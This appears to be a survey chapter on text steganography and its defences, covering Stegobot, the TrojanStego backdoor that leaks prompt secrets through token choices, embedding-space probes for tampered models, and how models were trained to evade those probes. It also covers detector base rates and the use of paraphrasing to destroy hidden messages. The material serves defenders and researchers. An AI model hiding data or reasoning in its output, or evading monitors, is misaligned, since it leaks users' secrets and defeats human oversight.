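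A 2026 phishing campaign used invisible characters to disguise words from email filters (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026, *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*). An invisible character in the middle of "invoice", for example, leaves the word looking normal to a person but can stop a filter from recognising it. The campaign sent up to 2.37 million emails on a weekday, according to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026). The technique is the reverse of steganography, because the human reader is meant to see the message and the software is not. A count of recent attacks with invisible characters is therefore poor evidence of how many people exchange secret messages.

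### Stegobot, a botnet that existed only in simulation

In *Stegobot*, Nagaraja, Singh and colleagues (2011) designed a network of infected computers that would communicate only through photos their owners were already sharing. When a victim uploads a picture to Facebook, the malware hides stolen data in it. A friend's infected computer receives the picture, extracts the data and passes it on in the friend's own photos, until it reaches the person controlling the network. Each computer contacts only those it would normally contact, so the traffic looks the same as before.

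Nagaraja and colleagues simulated this using data from the photo site Flickr, which covered 7,200 people, their friendships and 40 months of uploads. They assumed that half of the computers were infected. In the simulation, about 10% of the stolen data reached the controller. They estimated the total at between 21.6 and 86 megabytes a month.

The upper figure of 86 megabytes a month is misleading. In the only live test, the researchers uploaded 116 images to Facebook and downloaded them again to see whether the payload survived compression. The setting used for the upper figure hid about 40,000 bits in each image, but roughly 30% of them came back wrong. After the researchers excluded a few unsuitable images and repeated the data enough to remove nearly all errors, each image held about 6,000 bits. At that rate, the simulated network would have delivered about 14 megabytes a month.

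*Stegobot* is evidence that such a network could work if the infection spread as assumed, but not that anyone has built one. Latah's review sorts social-media bots into real, experimental and simulated, and lists *Stegobot* as simulated. It marks 14 bots simply as real, a label that seems to include some that researchers ran on live networks. The review lists steganography for only one of these, SLBot, which hid command addresses in media files. Most of the others used simple encoding, ordinary encryption or neither.

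AI-generated text would be a poor fit for a network like *Stegobot*, because victims would notice if the malware rewrote their photo captions, whereas they don't notice slightly altered pixels in the photos. An experimental bot in Latah's list avoids this problem by attaching invisible characters to the victim's own posts.

### Stealing data through a tampered model

Employees who steal files can hide them without a language model. Schneier on Security reports that US prosecutors accused Zheng Xiaoqing, an American convicted of spying for China, of hiding his employers' confidential files in a photo of a sunset. He then sent the photo to himself.

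A tampered model is more worrying because the person who sends the secret doesn't know they are sending it. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who retrains an open-weight model to hide parts of its prompt in its output, then publishes it as a useful tool for writing summaries or emails. An organisation downloads the model and uses it on confidential documents, perhaps on a computer with no internet connection. When the organisation later publishes one of the model's summaries or uses a model-written reply to answer the attacker's email, the attacker decodes the secret from the text without needing access to the organisation's computers.

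The method uses the number that each token has in a model's vocabulary. Even numbers stand for 0 and odd numbers for 1. During training, the model learns to choose its first 32 tokens so that they encode a four-letter secret from the prompt. The organisation runs the model with normal software, and nothing about the set-up looks unusual.

| Model | Whole secrets recovered, familiar prompts | Whole secrets recovered, new prompts | Accuracy of readers who knew some texts were suspect |
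|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 87% | 56% | 79% |
| Ministral 8B | 78% | 60% | 80% |
| Qwen 7B | 70% | 9% | 84% |

The secrets in these tests had not appeared in training. An attacker who can get several replies containing the same secret can recover it more reliably. Taking a majority vote on each bit across three replies from Ministral raised recovery on familiar prompts from 78% to 97%.

Secrets would be harder to extract from real documents than from the prompts in most tests, where the secret followed a label such as "Key:" at the start. When Meier and colleagues surrounded the secret with a long passage, the share of correct bits from Llama fell from 99% to 79%. At 79%, an attacker would probably fail to recover most secrets whole, because Qwen got 86% of its bits right on new prompts and only 9% of those secrets came through whole. Accuracy also fell for secrets longer than the 32 bits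 used in training. A four-digit code or a short name might leak, but a 256-bit encryption key is far longer than the secrets they tested.

Human readers did fairly well at spotting tampered models in the study by Meier and colleagues, although the paper concludes that its models can evade human detection. Each reader judged 200 texts one at a time, half of them from a tampered model. By majority vote, the readers caught 63% of the tampered Llama texts and wrongly suspected only 3% of the normal ones. The usual clues were strange spellings and capital letters, which appear when the natural token has the wrong kind of number. Office workers with no reason to be suspicious would probably attribute these to a mediocre model.

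The tampered models were also worse at some tasks, scoring 14 to 56 percentage points lower than the originals on a test of following precise instructions. An attacker could hide this by advertising the model for one narrow job. But an organisation that compares a downloaded model with the original on its own tasks might notice the difference and reject it.

A small amount of further training defends against this version of the attack. After training on about 1,500 ordinary examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and no secret came through intact. After 7,000, the bits were no more accurate than guesses. Paraphrasing the replies also destroys the hidden message. Meier and colleagues say that the problem exists only in models they retrained themselves, and that no deployed model is affected.

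### Looking inside a model for a leak

A defender who suspects a downloaded model might first compare its word choices with the original's, but a difference would not prove tampering, because retraining for an honest purpose also changes a model's probabilities. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) shows that a model can leak secrets while these changes stay within the normal range.

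They also point out that anyone who thinks to check whether token numbers are odd or even can read the payload in *TrojanStego*. Their own version divides the vocabulary using a secret key, so a defender can't easily read its payload this way. They therefore look at the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes before choosing each token.

Their test uses a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict a particular piece of information from those numbers. The defender gives the suspect model many prompts containing made-up secrets, records its internal activity, and trains the probe to predict the secrets from that activity. He then tests the probe on new prompts and repeats the process with the original model. A tampered model has to retain the secret until it picks its words, so the probe should find the secret more easily at that point. In the later stages of processing,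 probes recovered the secret up to 33% more accurately from tampered models than from the originals.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, tested this on five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using a linear probe and a small neural network. Together the two methods flagged all five models, but the neural network alone missed the tampered Llama model, and the linear probe alone missed one of the two Qwen models.

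An attacker who expects such probes can train a model to evade them. After this training, all five models passed both tests while still leaking between 58 and 79% of secrets in full. Westphal and colleagues restored detection by using prompts that repeat the same sentence with only a few topic words changed. They reasoned that the evasive models hid the secret by mixing it with incidental features of the prompt, such as its phrasing. With the phrasing fixed, both probes again flagged all five models.

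This is encouraging but some way from a routine security check. The defender needs the model's weights and the untampered original, so the check can't be used on models available only through a company's website. The defender also has to guess what kind of secret the model would leak. The secrets in these experiments were four characters long, and a model trained to leak customers' names might pass a test built around passwords. Westphal and colleagues set their false-alarm rate at 5% by repeating the measurement on unmodified models, so that rate may not hold for a model that someone retrained for legitimate reasons. An attacker who knows about the special prompts might also train the model to evade them.

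For most organisations, it is simpler to download models from the original developer and check that the files match the published ones. The probes are more useful to a website that distributes thousands of modified models, or to an agency that has reason to distrust a specific model.

### Little use, or use that nobody has seen

The spies, malware authors and thieves described above hid their messages in pictures, media files or invisible characters, not in a language model's choice of words. The tampered models existed only in research.

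Possibly almost nobody uses the method. It has no ready-made software, fails when two computers round numbers differently, and can hide less data than a photograph can. Criminals can get most of what they want from an encrypted messenger. The hacking group Turla used a misspelt comment to hide a message, which was apparently good enough for its purposes.

The other explanation is that people use it and nobody has noticed. Even a successful investigation can stay out of public view for years. In the 2010 case, the FBI copied the Russian program in 2005, but the public didn't learn of it until 2010. Before then, the press had carried years of unverifiable claims about hostile groups using steganography. *A real case of malicious steganography in the wild?* (Leichter, 2010) quotes a message from the security researcher Steven Bellovin that makes this point. Someone who had dismissed the whole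 idea for lack of proof would have been wrong about the Russians, although that doesn't make the other claims true.

How much an absence of cases proves depends on how often a user would get caught and the case made public. If each of N users independently has a probability p of being exposed, the chance that none of them is exposed is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If each malicious user of this channel independently had a 50% chance of being detected, five users would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time, so a lack of known cases would be good evidence that there were very few users. If the chance were 1%, even 100 users would all stay hidden about 37% of the time.

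If many ordinary criminals used stego text, cases should come to light, because police seize phones and computers, accomplices testify, and prosecutors describe the evidence in open court. A careful intelligence service's use could more easily stay hidden. It has few agents, and a government that discovers their method may prefer to keep quiet and go on reading the messages.

This channel could also become more attractive to malicious users. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data at Binghamton University, told Scientific American that "criminals will be using it", and that how safe it is depends on what kind of content becomes typical. As more people post AI-written text, a sender has more places where a stego text looks normal. An app that handled the keys, models and settings would remove the other main obstacle, and its appearance should concern defenders more than another small gain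 in bits per token.

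## Setting a detector's threshold and counting the false alarms

If very few people hide messages in AI-generated text, even a good detector will flag mostly innocent posts. Laboratory results don't show this, because researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of texts with and without hidden messages. Anyone thinking of monitoring a platform has to work out from those results how many alerts the detector would raise each day, and how many would be real.

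### From a laboratory score to a day's alerts

A detector gives each text a score and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that its operators set. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of texts with hidden messages that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose a platform carries 500 million posts a day and one in 100,000 contains a hidden message. The detector catches half of those posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

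| | Posts in a day | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a payload | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Innocent | 499,995,000 | about 5,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 2,000 is real. If each alert takes two minutes to review, the platform would need nearly 21,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the errors are independent, someone who posts once a day has a 97% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year.

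In a laboratory test with equal numbers of stego and cover texts, this detector would be right 74.5% of the time. Another detector could reach the same accuracy by catching 74.5% of stego texts and wrongly flagging 25.5% of cover texts, but on the platform that second detector would produce about 127 million false alarms a day. A defender who knows only a detector's accuracy therefore can't predict how many alerts it will produce.

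If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any test, the odds that a post has a payload are 1 to 99,999. An alert multiplies those odds by d/f, which here is 0.5/0.01 = 50, giving about 1 to 2,000. For half the alerts to be real, d/f would have to be about 100,000. A detector that caught half the stego texts would then have to flag no more than one innocent post in 200,000.

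### The same detector on a watch list

Suppose the team monitors only 1,000 accounts, each posting ten times a day, and one post in ten has a payload. That gives 1,000 stego posts and 9,000 innocent ones a day. The detector catches 500 of the stego posts and wrongly flags 90 of the innocent ones. Three people could review all 590 alerts, and about 85% of them would be real.

The detector still multiplies the odds by 50, but they now start at 1 to 9. Whatever evidence put those accounts on the list raised the odds more than the detector did.

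That evidence has to be good, because adding accounts to the list just in case makes each alert less likely to be real. If only ten of the 1,000 accounts hide anything, again in one post out of ten, the base rate falls to one in 1,000 and only about one alert in 21 is real. The false-alarm rate may also be different for accounts on the list. If they write in a language the detector handles badly and the rate rises to 10%, only 36% of the alerts in the first version of the example would be real. The team will also miss any sender who isn't on the list.

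### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that monitors computers for break-ins. It began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

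Axelsson then imagined a small organisation whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, would leave traces in one record in 50,000.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of the break-ins barely changes how much the security officer can trust an alarm, but a higher false-alarm rate makes the alarms almost worthless. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, but the conclusion holds whenever the events to be detected are rare.

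Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Axelsson also expected a security officer to end up ignoring every alarm, including the real ones. If only one alert in 2,000 were real, a monitoring team would probably start ignoring alerts long before it found its first hidden message.

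The absence of an alarm is not very informative either. In the platform example, a post picked at random has a one in 100,000 chance of carrying a payload, and an unflagged post has about a one in 200,000 chance. Even without running a detector, a company could correctly advertise that 99.999% of the posts on its platform are free of hidden messages.

### What the area under the curve measures

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random stego text higher than a random innocent one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

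The AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from zero to 100%. On a platform with 500 million posts a day, a team could hardly use a rate above one in 100,000, which would mean 5,000 false alarms a day. The usable part of the ROC graph is therefore the leftmost 0.001% of its width. A detector that caught nothing there would lose at most 0.00001 from its AUC. Similarly, a detector with an AUC of 0.999 might catch nothing at any false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Axelsson cut off one of his ROC graphs at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% so that readers could see the part that mattered.

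A detector with a poor AUC can also be useful. Suppose a badly written program leaves an unmistakable trace in 30% of its stego texts and none in the rest. A detector that looks for the trace and otherwise guesses has an AUC of

0.3 + 0.7 / 2 = 0.65,

yet it can catch 30% of the texts with no false alarms at all. A team should therefore ask for the detection rate at the false-alarm rate it can afford.

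### The University of Florida experiment

In *Leveraging Generative Models for Covert Messaging*, Bauer, Howes and colleagues built a complete system for sending hidden messages through public posts and measured how easily a warden could detect it. They first posted the paper in 2021, and the 2024 version still used GPT-2, so its detection rates are for an outdated model.

The system encrypted a message and used arithmetic coding to hide it in text from the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers had trained this model further on #news posts from Mastodon, a social network, so that its output would fit in. Bob had to find Alice's posts among everyone else's, so he too faced a base-rate problem. He looked for a two-byte tag that both of them could compute from their key. Only one innocent post in 65,536 would match a given tag by chance, and a further five-byte check would almost certainly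 reject those, but a warden without the key has no comparable test.

Bauer and colleagues assumed that the warden could see the whole platform and knew everything about the system except the key. For the main test, they trained a separate RoBERTa classifier for each kind of generated post, each time using 10,000 real #news posts and 10,000 generated ones. In one further test, they used a classifier trained only on the output of unadapted GPT-2.

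| Posts the classifier had to find | AUC | Share caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted GPT-2, no payload | 0.998 | 90.07% |
| Adapted GPT-2, no payload | 0.801 | 15.2% |
| Adapted GPT-2, with payload | 0.833 | 2.7% |
| The same, but the classifier knew only unadapted GPT-2 | 0.618 | 1.7% |

The second and third rows show how an AUC can mislead. The classifier had a higher AUC on posts with a payload than on posts without one, but at the strict threshold it caught less than a fifth as many. It was also comparing machine-written posts with real ones, so it mostly learned to recognise GPT-2's writing. Unadapted GPT-2 was easy to recognise because its posts didn't read like news.

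Bauer and colleagues then calculated what a warden with the 2.7% detection rate would find among 100,000 posts.

| | Base rate of 0.1% | Base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Stego posts | 100 | 10 |
| Caught | 3 | 0 |
| Missed | 97 | 10 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 2.6% | 0.27% |

At the lower base rate, the warden would expect to catch about one stego post and raise about 370 false alarms for every 370,000 posts he scanned. These figures are uncertain because the test was small. Each set contained 11,000 generated posts, which left 1,000 for testing after training. If the test used as many real posts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means the classifier wrongly flagged just one of them.

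A different test did much better against careless schemes. A warden who knows the model, prompt and settings can try to decode every post. If Alice's software chooses only among the 100 most likely tokens at each step, all her posts will decode. None of 1,000 real Mastodon posts did, because people sometimes use a word outside that list. With a list of 2,000 tokens, 95.3% of the real posts decoded, so this simple version of the test ruled out few of them. Bauer and colleagues avoided the weakness by letting their own software use the whole vocabulary. Innocent posts from an AI model with a similar cut-off would probably decode more often than human ones, so the test works best on a platform where people write nearly everything themselves.

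### Flagging accounts instead of posts

An account that repeatedly hides messages gives the warden more evidence than a single post does. Bauer and colleagues simulated 10,000 users with 100 posts each, and 100 of these users hid messages in some of their posts. They ran their strongest classifier on every post and averaged each user's highest scores.

| Share of a sender's posts with a payload | Senders flagged, of 100 | Innocent users flagged, of 9,900 | Share of alerts that are real | Senders flagged at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
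|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 1,908 | 1.3% | about 1 |
| 10% | 78 | 2,090 | 3.6% | about 2 |
| 20% | 94 | 918 | 9.3% | about 9 |
| 40% | 99 | 146 | 40.4% | about 81 |

The three middle columns use the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. That is a common choice but a bad one here, because it doesn't account for innocent users outnumbering senders 99 to one. The last column uses a stricter threshold, which would flag about ten innocent users. For senders who hide messages in 40% of their posts, the warden then misses 18 of the 99 he would otherwise have caught, but the share of alerts that are real rises from four in ten to nearly nine in ten.

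Combining posts helps a great deal against heavy users but hardly at all against occasional ones. Alice can become an occasional user by spreading her messages over several accounts or writing more ordinary posts in between. The simulation also favoured the warden by assuming that one user in 100 was a sender and by matching the number of scores it averaged to the share of posts with a payload, which a real warden wouldn't know. If one user in 100,000 were a sender, only about one alert in 125 would be real, even with the strict threshold and the heaviest users.

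### What better models have changed

Bauer and colleagues expected larger models to be even harder to detect at low false-alarm rates, though they didn't test any. Current models write more naturally than GPT-2, which weakens the main clue their classifier used. AI-generated posts have also become common. If one innocent post in ten came from a model, a perfect detector of AI writing would flag 50 million innocent posts a day on the platform in the first example, and an alert would raise the odds that a post hides a payload only tenfold.

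Where AI text is normal, the detection rate against a perfectly secure scheme equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. An alert therefore doesn't change the odds that a text contains a hidden message.

Newer chat models hide fewer bits per token, which favours defenders. The adapted GPT-2 carried 1.88 bits per token, while more recent chat models following instructions carried between 0.67 and 1.6. The system built by Bauer and colleagues also adds at least 64 bits to each message so that Bob can find and check it. At 0.67 bits per token, those bits alone take about 96 tokens, more than a 280-character post contains. A sender who uses a fluent chat model therefore has to post more, and an account with more stego posts is easier to investigate by other means.

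### Two million pictures from eBay

In early 2001, newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in online images, including on auction sites, but gave no evidence that anyone could check. *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) describes the best-known search for hidden messages on public websites. Provos and Honeyman downloaded two million images linked to eBay auctions and tested them for traces of JSteg, JPHide and OutGuess, three popular programs for hiding messages in images.

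Provos and Honeyman's detector flagged about 17,000 images, or roughly 0.85%, although they also give the share as over 1%. About 15,000 of these appeared to contain messages hidden with JPHide. Provos and Honeyman then used about 60 computers to try to open the suspicious images by guessing passwords from a dictionary. They mixed in images of their own with known passwords to check that the machines were working. The computers found those passwords but no genuine messages.

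The detector had earlier raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera. But many pictures on the web were of poor quality, and the detector also reacted to drawings and to paintings with plain backgrounds. LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography* describes a follow-up search of a million images from Usenet, an older network of discussion groups, in which the detector flagged about 20,000, or 2%. The researchers used a larger dictionary and again found no message.

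Provos and Honeyman considered three explanations: hardly anyone used steganography online, people used programs the detector couldn't recognise, or every user had chosen a strong password. They thought the first most likely, partly because an earlier study had found that a dictionary could break nearly 25% of passwords. We can use their figures to make a rough estimate of how strong this evidence is. In calibration, the detector missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide messages. In the worst case, the search would detect 40% of the messages and open a quarter of those, so it had about a 10% chance of finding any one message. The chance of missing all of thirty JPHide messages would then be only about 4%.

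The search is therefore good evidence that the eBay images contained no more than a few dozen JPHide messages. It is much weaker evidence about OutGuess, because the tests couldn't detect the latest version and the researchers couldn't reliably confirm a correct password guess for the older one. The search would also almost certainly have missed messages like the Russian agents', because they used a private program and a long password.

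### Records a monitoring team should keep

A monitoring team needs to write down the base rate it assumes, because nobody has measured it. *StegoAppDB* (2019), which describes a collection of images for testing forensic tools, reports no known published study of how many people use steganography. Informal estimates differ widely. An email exchange in *Maybe no stego on eBay afterall* (Wayner, 2002) quotes one figure of 0.6% for suspicious eBay pictures and another of one real message in every 15 to 20 million files, and includes a complaint that nobody had published any examples. A team should repeat its calculations for several base rates. With the detector in the first example, one alert in 21 is real if one post in 1,000 has a payload, but only one in 200,000 if one post in ten million does.

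The team has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic, as the eBay search showed. Axelsson suspected a similar problem in a US military test of intrusion detectors, which used new attacks in the final evaluation but apparently kept the background traffic the same. A random sample of posts is enough to estimate an upper limit, because the false-alarm rate can hardly exceed the share of all posts that the detector flags. If the detector flags none of n posts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so confirming a rate of one in 200,000 takes about 600,000 posts. The team should keep separate figures for each language and for accounts that normally post AI text, and measure again when the detector or the traffic changes.

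The team should record a separate detection rate for each type of channel. A filter may find every invisible character but miss messages hidden in word choices, and a classifier that works on one hiding program may fail on another. *StegoAppDB* reports that three off-the-shelf detection packages, including the one Provos wrote, could not reliably find images made with recent methods. The team can measure its own rates by planting test messages in the traffic, as Provos and Honeyman did, and varying the payload length and the share of an account's posts that carry a message. Each entry should include the threshold and the false-alarm rate it produced, because a detection rate means little without them.

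The team should also record how long each alert takes to review and how often the review establishes whether a message is hidden. At two minutes per alert, reviewers on the platform in the first example would spend about 67 hours for every real message flagged, while those working from the watch list would spend less than two and a half minutes. Both figures assume that a reviewer can recognise a real message. Provos and Honeyman could try passwords on a suspicious picture, but a reviewer who looks at a flagged weather post without the key sees only a weather post. The team should log such alerts as unresolved, because counting them as hits or false alarms would distort the rates it calculates later.

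## Rewriting or cleaning text instead of detecting messages

In the Second World War, American postal censors reworded telegrams without having to know which ones hid a message. If a sender and recipient had agreed that "dead" and "deceased" meant different things, changing one to the other spoiled their signal, while an ordinary telegram kept its meaning. Some censors also deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. The Director of Censorship's *U. S. Censorship Regulations* (1943) applied to every communication between the United States and a foreign country, including phone calls and messages carried by pigeon.

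A defender who can alter texts can use a language model to reword all of them or only those a detector flags. Rewording everything requires no detector, so there are no false alarms, but it changes every innocent text. Rewording only flagged texts leaves most people's texts unchanged but lets through every message the detector misses.

### When altering a text closes the channel

According to Anderson, an active warden can block a hidden channel completely under two conditions. The warden's model of the communication must be at least as good as the prisoners', and the hidden information must be cleanly separable from the visible information, so that the warden can replace the hidden part with noise. Alice's weather post meets the second condition. If the warden tosses a coin to choose between "grey" and "overcast" wherever both would do, Bob can no longer recover the hidden message, but readers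 can still learn what the weather is like.

If the warden changes only some of the choices, part of the channel survives. Suppose each choice carries one bit and he reverses it with probability q. By a standard result in information theory, each choice can then carry at most

1 − H(q) = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

bits. The limit is 0.53 bits if he reverses one choice in ten, 0.19 if he reverses one in four, and zero if he reverses half. Alice needs redundancy to get near these limits, so she has to write more text for the same message. Anderson points out that she can also use her key to decide which parts of a cover carry the payload. A warden who can add only a little noise without spoiling the cover then can't aim it, and he can only reduce the capacity.

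Schemes that hide bits in a language model's token choices are much more fragile than this calculation suggests, because one changed word can corrupt everything Bob decodes after it. When Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested arithmetic coding in *Semantic Steganography*, only 1 to 6% of the hidden messages decoded correctly after one random token was deleted. Most messages that survived such changes did so because the change came near the end of the text.

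Perfectly secure schemes can be just as fragile, since their proofs assume a warden who reads the text but doesn't change it. A defender who can't detect such a scheme may still be able to destroy its messages by rewriting the text.

### What each kind of cleaning removes

| Intervention | What it destroys | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Removing invisible characters | Zero-width characters and similar codes | Look-alike letters, spacing, wording and meaning |
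| Standardising format | Patterns in spaces, line breaks and punctuation; look-alike letters if the software replaces them | Wording and meaning |
| Paraphrasing with a language model | Most messages in synonyms, token choices, sentence lengths or first letters | Facts, names, numbers and many code words |

Removing invisible characters takes little computation and works reliably. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a filter that deletes every character the Unicode standard classes as a format control. It stopped all the messages they had hidden in invisible characters but none of those they had hidden in word choices.

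The filter would also damage some legitimate text. One of the characters used to carry hidden bits in the test, the zero-width non-joiner, is a normal part of Persian spelling. Many emoji that show a family or a profession depend on a similar character. Dimgba and Williams warn that such rules need testing on multilingual text before deployment. A safer filter would take the language into account and remove these characters only where they have no function.

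A Cyrillic "а" in an English word passes this filter because it is an ordinary visible letter. Software that standardises format can replace it with the Latin "a", though it must leave Russian text alone. The software can also reduce repeated spaces to one, choose a single style of quotation mark and set line breaks by a fixed rule. Reducing the spaces would have erased the identities that Thatcher's word processors supposedly encoded in the spacing between words. It can also break a Python program, where the spaces at the start of a line determine which instructions belong together.

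Neither kind of cleaning affects a message hidden in the wording, so the defender has to paraphrase the text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to do this. The model must keep every fact, argument and hedge, but replace the word choices, sentence structure and punctuation. It must also assume that the original may hide information in first letters, synonyms, sentence lengths or anything else that can vary without changing the meaning.

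A message in agreed code words can survive rewriting because the rewriter must keep every fact. If "a good book" means the meeting is off, a faithful rewriter might change it to "a good novel", and Bob would still understand. A paraphrase of Velvalee Dickinson's letter would still have reported three damaged dolls in a hospital.

Paraphrasing text leaves little capacity for messages hidden in its wording. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 256-bit message would need about 85 kilobytes, or 14,000 words.

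### The StegoGuard-LM experiment

Dimgba and Williams measured how much of this protection remains when a detector decides which texts to rewrite. They started with 160 clean responses from two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The responses covered ten conversational and technical topics and were about 64 or 256 tokens long.

They then tried to hide a message in each response through three separate channels. The rank channel used a key to split the eight most likely tokens at each step into two groups, and each message bit determined which group the next token came from, so the channel carried one bit per token. The synonym channel replaced words in the finished text and carried only one to four bits per response. The third channel inserted invisible characters that encoded eight bits. 52 responses had no word that the synonym channel could use. All three channels worked in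 104 responses, which gave 416 texts to compare, including the clean versions.

The detector used only the prompt and the response. It combined 17 measurements, mostly of how probable two smaller language models rated the text. A separate scanner checked for invisible characters. A Google model with 2 billion parameters rewrote the text. Dimgba and Williams counted a message as stopped if Bob's decoder couldn't recover the complete message.

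| Outcome, out of 104 | Everything altered | Only flagged texts altered, sensitive setting | Only flagged texts altered, about 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter destroyed nearly every synonym message it received, but at the strict setting the detector sent it only one of the 104, so even a perfect rewriter could have stopped only that one. The strict detector flagged synonym messages exactly as often as clean text, so its alerts did not help identify them. At the sensitive setting, it flagged 69% of the synonym messages and 34% of the clean responses, so an alert only doubled the odds that a text contained a synonym message.

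This weakness was not visible in the detector's overall score, an AUC of 0.90 for the three channels combined. Separately, the AUC was 0.99 for rank messages, 0.73 for synonyms and 1.00 for invisible characters. Rank messages are easier to find than synonym messages because they change the choice of token throughout the text, while the synonym channel changes at most a few words. A company that tested the detector only on the three channels combined might have bought a system that stopped half of all attacks but almost none of one kind.

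Dimgba and Williams also tried making the rewriting unpredictable by choosing words at random, but this did not improve the results. Messages hidden in the choice of synonyms survived 10 of 312 of these rewrites.

In another test with 48 of the responses, senders had four attempts and learned after each one whether the message had arrived. Senders who switched channels after a failure got 12 of 48 messages through on the last attempt, compared with 6 for senders who never changed anything and 7 for those who tried variants within one channel. The gain from switching was not statistically significant after Dimgba and Williams corrected for multiple comparisons. The detector had also trained on most of the same responses. Switching is still the obvious strategy for a sender, since every rank message failed and some synonym messages arrived.

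The experiment was small and tightly controlled, so its percentages don't predict how a system would perform on real traffic. In the main comparison, three quarters of the texts contained a hidden message, and every response had room for all three channels. The synonym messages were also so short that Bob could have guessed a one-bit message correctly half the time without reading anything.

The warning about relying on a detector applies even more to better hiding schemes, which Dimgba and Williams didn't test. If someone used a perfectly secure scheme where AI text is normal, rewriting only the text flagged by a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would leave 99% of the messages untouched.

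### Schemes that aim to survive rewriting

Alice can respond by choosing a scheme that tolerates changes to the text. Yan and colleagues found that papers on hiding messages increasingly report error rates as the designers of these schemes pay more attention to robustness.

Adding an error-correcting code to an ordinary scheme isn't enough to make a hidden message survive changes to the text. *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization* (2026) reports a test of this on adaptive dynamic grouping, one of the older token-based schemes. After the text was altered, about half of the decoded bits were wrong, with or without the code. That is no better than random guessing, so the code had no information it could use to correct the errors.

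Designers therefore have to limit the damage from each change before they correct the remaining errors. *STEAD* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, in which tokens chosen at the same time don't affect one another. It hides the same bits in each of these tokens, so the recipient can still read them if someone changes one token. This reduces capacity, because five tokens with the same bits carry no more information than one.

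The 2026 scheme based on sentence embeddings hides its payload in the meaning of whole sentences. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, and it may change little when someone replaces a word. In the main tests, the scheme sent about three times as much data as the message required. Those tests inserted, deleted and replaced words, which is much milder than a rewrite by a language model.

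Bai and colleagues tested a full rewrite by GPT-4. Their scheme uses the message to choose items such as a person, a place or a period of time, and a language model writes a sentence that mentions them. The recipient's model picks out the items and converts them back into bits. In one example, the items were "Mr. Kee" and "many years", and the sentence could mention no other person or time. The model's first attempt broke this rule by mentioning children he taught. It eventually wrote "Mr. Kee fostered wisdom over many years."

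After GPT-4 had paraphrased the sentences, Bob recovered the message from 42% of those with one item and 21% of those with four. He recovered none of the messages hidden with arithmetic coding, which was tested for comparison. More messages survived when the paraphrase was more faithful, and Bob recovered more than 75% of them from paraphrases that scored above 0.9 on an automatic measure of similar meaning. A defender who tells the rewriter to preserve every fact therefore helps this kind of message survive.

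A longer message is much harder to deliver. The scheme carried about 28.5 bits per sentence, so a 256-bit message takes nine sentences. If each had a 42% chance of surviving, all nine would survive only about once in 2,500 attempts. Sending every sentence in five different versions would raise each one's chance to

1 − 0.58⁵ ≈ 93%,

provided that the versions survived independently and Bob could recognise a correct one. The whole message would then arrive about 54% of the time, but Alice would have to write 45 sentences.

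Even without those repeats, the scheme carried only 0.40 bits per token, less than the 0.67 to 1.6 that token-based schemes carried with other chat models. It carried more than the token-based schemes in Bai and colleagues' own comparison, but their prompts for those schemes gave the model very little choice of words.

*Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) also reports schemes whose messages remain recoverable after deliberate paraphrasing, and the software is public. Rewriting all text should therefore destroy most messages from senders who didn't plan for it. Senders who did could still get a date or short instruction through, but long messages would be slow and conspicuous.

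### What rewriting costs honest users

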